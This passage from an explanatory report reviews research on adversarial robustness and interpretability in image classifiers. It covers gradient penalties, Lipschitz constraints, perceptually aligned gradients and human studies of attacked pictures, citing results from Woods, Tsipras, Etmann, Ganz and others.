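In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) took their inspiration directly from the Lipschitz constraint. During training, they pick one of the network's outputs at random, compute how fast it changes with each colour value, and add the average of the squared rates to the loss. This pushes the gradient toward zero at the training pictures but sets no limit anywhere else, so it provides no certificate.

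To measure robustness, they plot accuracy against the size of the attack and take the area between this curve and the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the picture. Size here is the root-mean-square change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are their main results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy without attack (%) | Robustness area |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 0.0013 |
| Adversarial training | 87.4 | 0.0107 |
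| Gradient penalty | 68.7 | 0.0151 |
| Both | 68.4 | 0.0197 |

The adversarially trained network did no better than guessing once attacks reached an L2 size of about 1.7. For the network with both defences, this happened at about 3.9.

Woods and colleagues hoped the boundary would lie far enough from each picture for the smallest attack to serve as an explanation, showing what would have to change in the picture for the network to give a different answer. This is almost exactly the appearance claim, and their results mostly did not support it. They write that the boundary "was not always sufficiently distant" to reveal meaningful features. Apart from the largest examples, they found the smallest attacks on CIFAR-10 "largely imperceptible for all networks".

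They therefore made their explanations by changing each picture by a fixed amount, whether or not a smaller change would have altered the label. On CIFAR-10 the amount was 0.1 or 0.15 per value, an L2 distance of 5.5 or 8.3. Both distances are greater than the 3.61 between the closest pictures of different classes in Risse and colleagues' sample.

At these larger sizes, the pictures are often striking. An attack that turned a sandwich into a doughnut opened a hole along a wrinkle in the bun, and one that turned it into a horse added legs. For one CIFAR-10 photograph and ten target classes, the researchers judged the picture from the network with both defences the most convincing seven times, the one from the network with only the penalty twice, and the one from the adversarially trained network once. This suggests that adding the penalty to adversarial training makes the pictures more convincing,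 but the penalised networks were also more robust and much less accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Some attacks changed a picture toward a class in a way that no person would. One attack, meant to make a network more confident that a photograph of a cat showed a cat, darkened the cat's body and almost entirely removed its face. Woods and colleagues suggest that the face was too small for the network to recognise. On ImageNet, attacks toward "great white shark" mainly added water, since few other classes contain so much of it. Water is the same sort of shortcut as the backgrounds in the example of the dogs and cats.

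The penalty also made attacks on ImageNet harder. The robustness area rose from 0.0004 for an ordinary network to 0.0053 for one with both defences, while accuracy fell from 65.6% to 42.2%. From these figures, we can estimate that the smallest successful attack on a correctly labelled picture had an average L2 size of about 4.9, roughly twenty times the average for the ordinary network. But an attack of that size is only about 4% of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, or about 3 grey levels per value, so it is hard to see.

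### Faint features

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the gradients are readable because a robust classifier has to give up certain features. Their mathematical example has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, and each is 0.04 on average for class +1 and −0.04 for class −1 but varies by about 1 from one input to the next. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of all 10,000 predicts it correctly almost every time.

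An attacker who may change every feature by 0.08 can give the weak features the same distribution they have in the other class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs in this task has at most 19% accuracy under that attack. Adversarial training avoids the problem by producing a classifier that ignores the weak features. This classifier is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, and an attacker can fool it only by making a large change to the strong feature.

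One of their theorems applies directly to the classifiers in this report. It concerns a support vector machine trained with hinge loss. The machine's weight vector has length 1, so its score is 1-Lipschitz. On the task above, it is right more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy falls below 1% when the attacker can change each feature by 0.08.

The certificates are still valid, because a change of 0.08 in each of 10,000 features has an L2 length of 8. In L2 distance, the weak features are harder to attack than the strong one. A 1-Lipschitz score that combines the weak features equally is about 4 for a typical member of class +1, while a score that uses only the strong feature is 1. A defender who wants large certified radii would therefore choose the weak features. The attack that fools this classifier is large and moves the input toward the other class, but someone inspecting the features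 one at a time would not notice it.

Whether a robust classifier must use visible features thus depends on which distance measure limits the attacker. Adversarial training against small changes to every feature removes the weak features in this example, but an L2 constraint doesn't. It does rule out features that are faint even when taken together, such as Prach and Lampert's 17th coordinate.

Faint features matter in real photographs too, as Prach and Lampert's experiments suggested. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts another experiment, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned only from attacked pictures, each labelled with the wrong class that another network had given it. A picture of a bird that the other network classified as a bicycle, for example, was labelled "bicycle". The new network then did well on unaltered photographs, so the attacks must have added real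 characteristics of the target class, even though people couldn't see them. In that sense, attacks on ordinary networks may already move pictures toward the other class without making them look like it.

### Gradients that resemble the picture

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a more geometric explanation. They note that Anil and colleagues had already seen readable gradients in Lipschitz-constrained networks, without explaining them. Their own explanation starts with a linear score that has no constant term, such as 0.6a + 0.8b. The distance from a picture to its boundary is

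(length of the picture) · |cosine of the angle between the picture and the gradient|.

For the two-pixel image (0.9, 0.7), the length is 1.14 and the distance is 1.1. For a given image, the distance can increase only if the gradient turns toward the image, so a more robust classifier has a gradient that looks more like its input. Etmann and colleagues call the above product the "alignment" of the gradient with the image.

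They tested this on 16 MNIST networks and several ImageNet networks, penalising the gradient of the loss by different amounts to vary the networks' robustness. The typical alignment rose steadily with the typical size of the smallest attack found on ImageNet, but levelled off after an initial rise on MNIST. The relationship was weaker for individual pictures than for whole networks, because the networks aren't linear.

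This can explain why robust networks have readable gradients, but it doesn't support the claim that a successful attack must look like the other class. The distance to the decision boundary is largest when the gradient is an exact copy of the picture. The gradient would then be perfectly readable, but the smallest attack would subtract the whole picture and leave a black rectangle, which looks like neither class.

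Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with readability. On MNIST, for example, the black background adds nothing to the product of image and gradient, even where the network is responding to the absence of a stroke.

### Staying among realistic pictures

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) instead examines which kinds of change to a picture a network is robust to. Realistic pictures fill a thin region called the manifold, and a change can stay within it or leave it. A network is robust off the manifold if changes that leave it hardly affect the network's scores. The gradient then points mainly along the manifold, toward other realistic pictures.

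The tilted score in the earlier two-point example lacks this kind of robustness. The data vary only from west to east, but moving north or south changes the score almost three times as much as moving the same distance east or west. Its hinge loss is still zero, so on this account zero hinge loss doesn't guarantee a readable gradient.

The researchers trained networks of varying robustness on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They compared each network's gradients with a separate estimate of the direction in which a picture becomes more probable. The match was best for networks of intermediate robustness. People couldn't interpret the gradients of weakly robust networks or of excessively robust ones, which were also less accurate. This makes sense if a network that has to ignore very large changes also ends up ignoring some differences between the classes.

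Woods and colleagues' ImageNet results don't quite fit this pattern. The pictures they found simplest and most coherent came from their most strongly penalised networks, which were only 22% to 24% accurate. But they judged attacks of a fixed size by eye, while *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* measured gradients at unaltered images, so the two results may not conflict.

For Lipschitz-constrained networks, the practical consequence is that a tighter constraint won't necessarily make attacks easier to read.

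### Readable gradients without robustness

*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested the reverse, whether training a network to have gradients that people can read makes it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad added a term to the training loss that rewards such gradients. Under attack, the resulting networks were significantly more robust than ordinary ones, and robustness increased as the gradients became better aligned with human perception. Adding the same term to adversarial training also improved robustness.

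This is good evidence that the two properties tend to develop together, but a readable gradient doesn't guarantee robustness. In the two-pixel example, changing the score from 0.6a + 0.8b − 0.7 to 0.6a + 0.8b − 1.09 leaves the gradient unchanged but moves the boundary, so the smallest attack on (0.9, 0.7) shrinks from 0.4 to 0.01.

Among real networks too, the more robust ones don't always produce more coherent pictures. On ImageNet, Woods and colleagues got their most coherent pictures from networks with robustness areas of 0.0037 and 0.0038, lower than the 0.0053 of the network with both defences. Kaur and colleagues compared their smoothed network with a version also trained on attacked pictures. The second version's pictures looked about equally good, although earlier work had found that its certified accuracy was much better.

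Meaningful-looking attacks therefore don't prove that a defence works. PGD may produce a convincing picture of the target class even when a different search finds a much smaller, invisible change. Ganz and colleagues also measured robustness with attacks, not certificates. Certificates remain an advantage of Lipschitz constraints, even if readable gradients aren't unique to them.

### What people see in attacked pictures

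In most of these experiments, the researchers looked at the pictures and described them. Woods and colleagues also collected labels, as part of trying to improve their networks. They attacked the training pictures of a penalised CIFAR-10 network with 82.5% accuracy until the network's confidence in a wrong class was at least 50 percentage points higher than in any other class. Woods and Chen then marked each picture as still showing its original class, no longer showing it, or unclear.

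The two labellers marked 1,331 of the 2,731 pictures (49%) as unchanged. These attacks had gone well past the decision boundary, so attacks that only just crossed it would presumably have left even more pictures unchanged. The labels are rough, since both labellers knew the purpose of the pictures and agreed on only 68% of the 106 they both saw. But even if we count every unclear case as a change, about half of these confident errors didn't look like a change of class.

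The network had neither a true Lipschitz constraint nor a hinge-KR loss, so this doesn't refute Serrurier and colleagues' claim. But it shows that large attacks on a network can produce impressive pictures even though the network still makes many mistakes that a person wouldn't.

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo ran the most direct test on people, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* summarises. They adversarially trained ImageNet networks to withstand L2 changes of size 1, 3 or 10. They then made attacks of up to size 30 on these networks and showed people the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds. The attacks changed which category people reported, but random changes of size 30 did not, so the effect depended on the direction of the attack and not just its size.

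A change of size 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, and it averages about 20 grey levels per value. The attacks therefore changed the pictures much less than blending in a photograph from the other class would. They were also larger than any change the networks had been trained to resist. A network trained to resist changes of size 3 might change its answer at size 5, long before a person would. To test whether a successful attack must look like the other class, the researchers would have to show people each picture at the point where the network's label changes.

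People also had less than a second to look. With more time, they might notice that a picture shows an altered dog rather than a cat. But if their judgment does change at size 30, a certified radius above 30 around one of these photographs would be too large, for the same reason as with the goldfinch and the pineapple.
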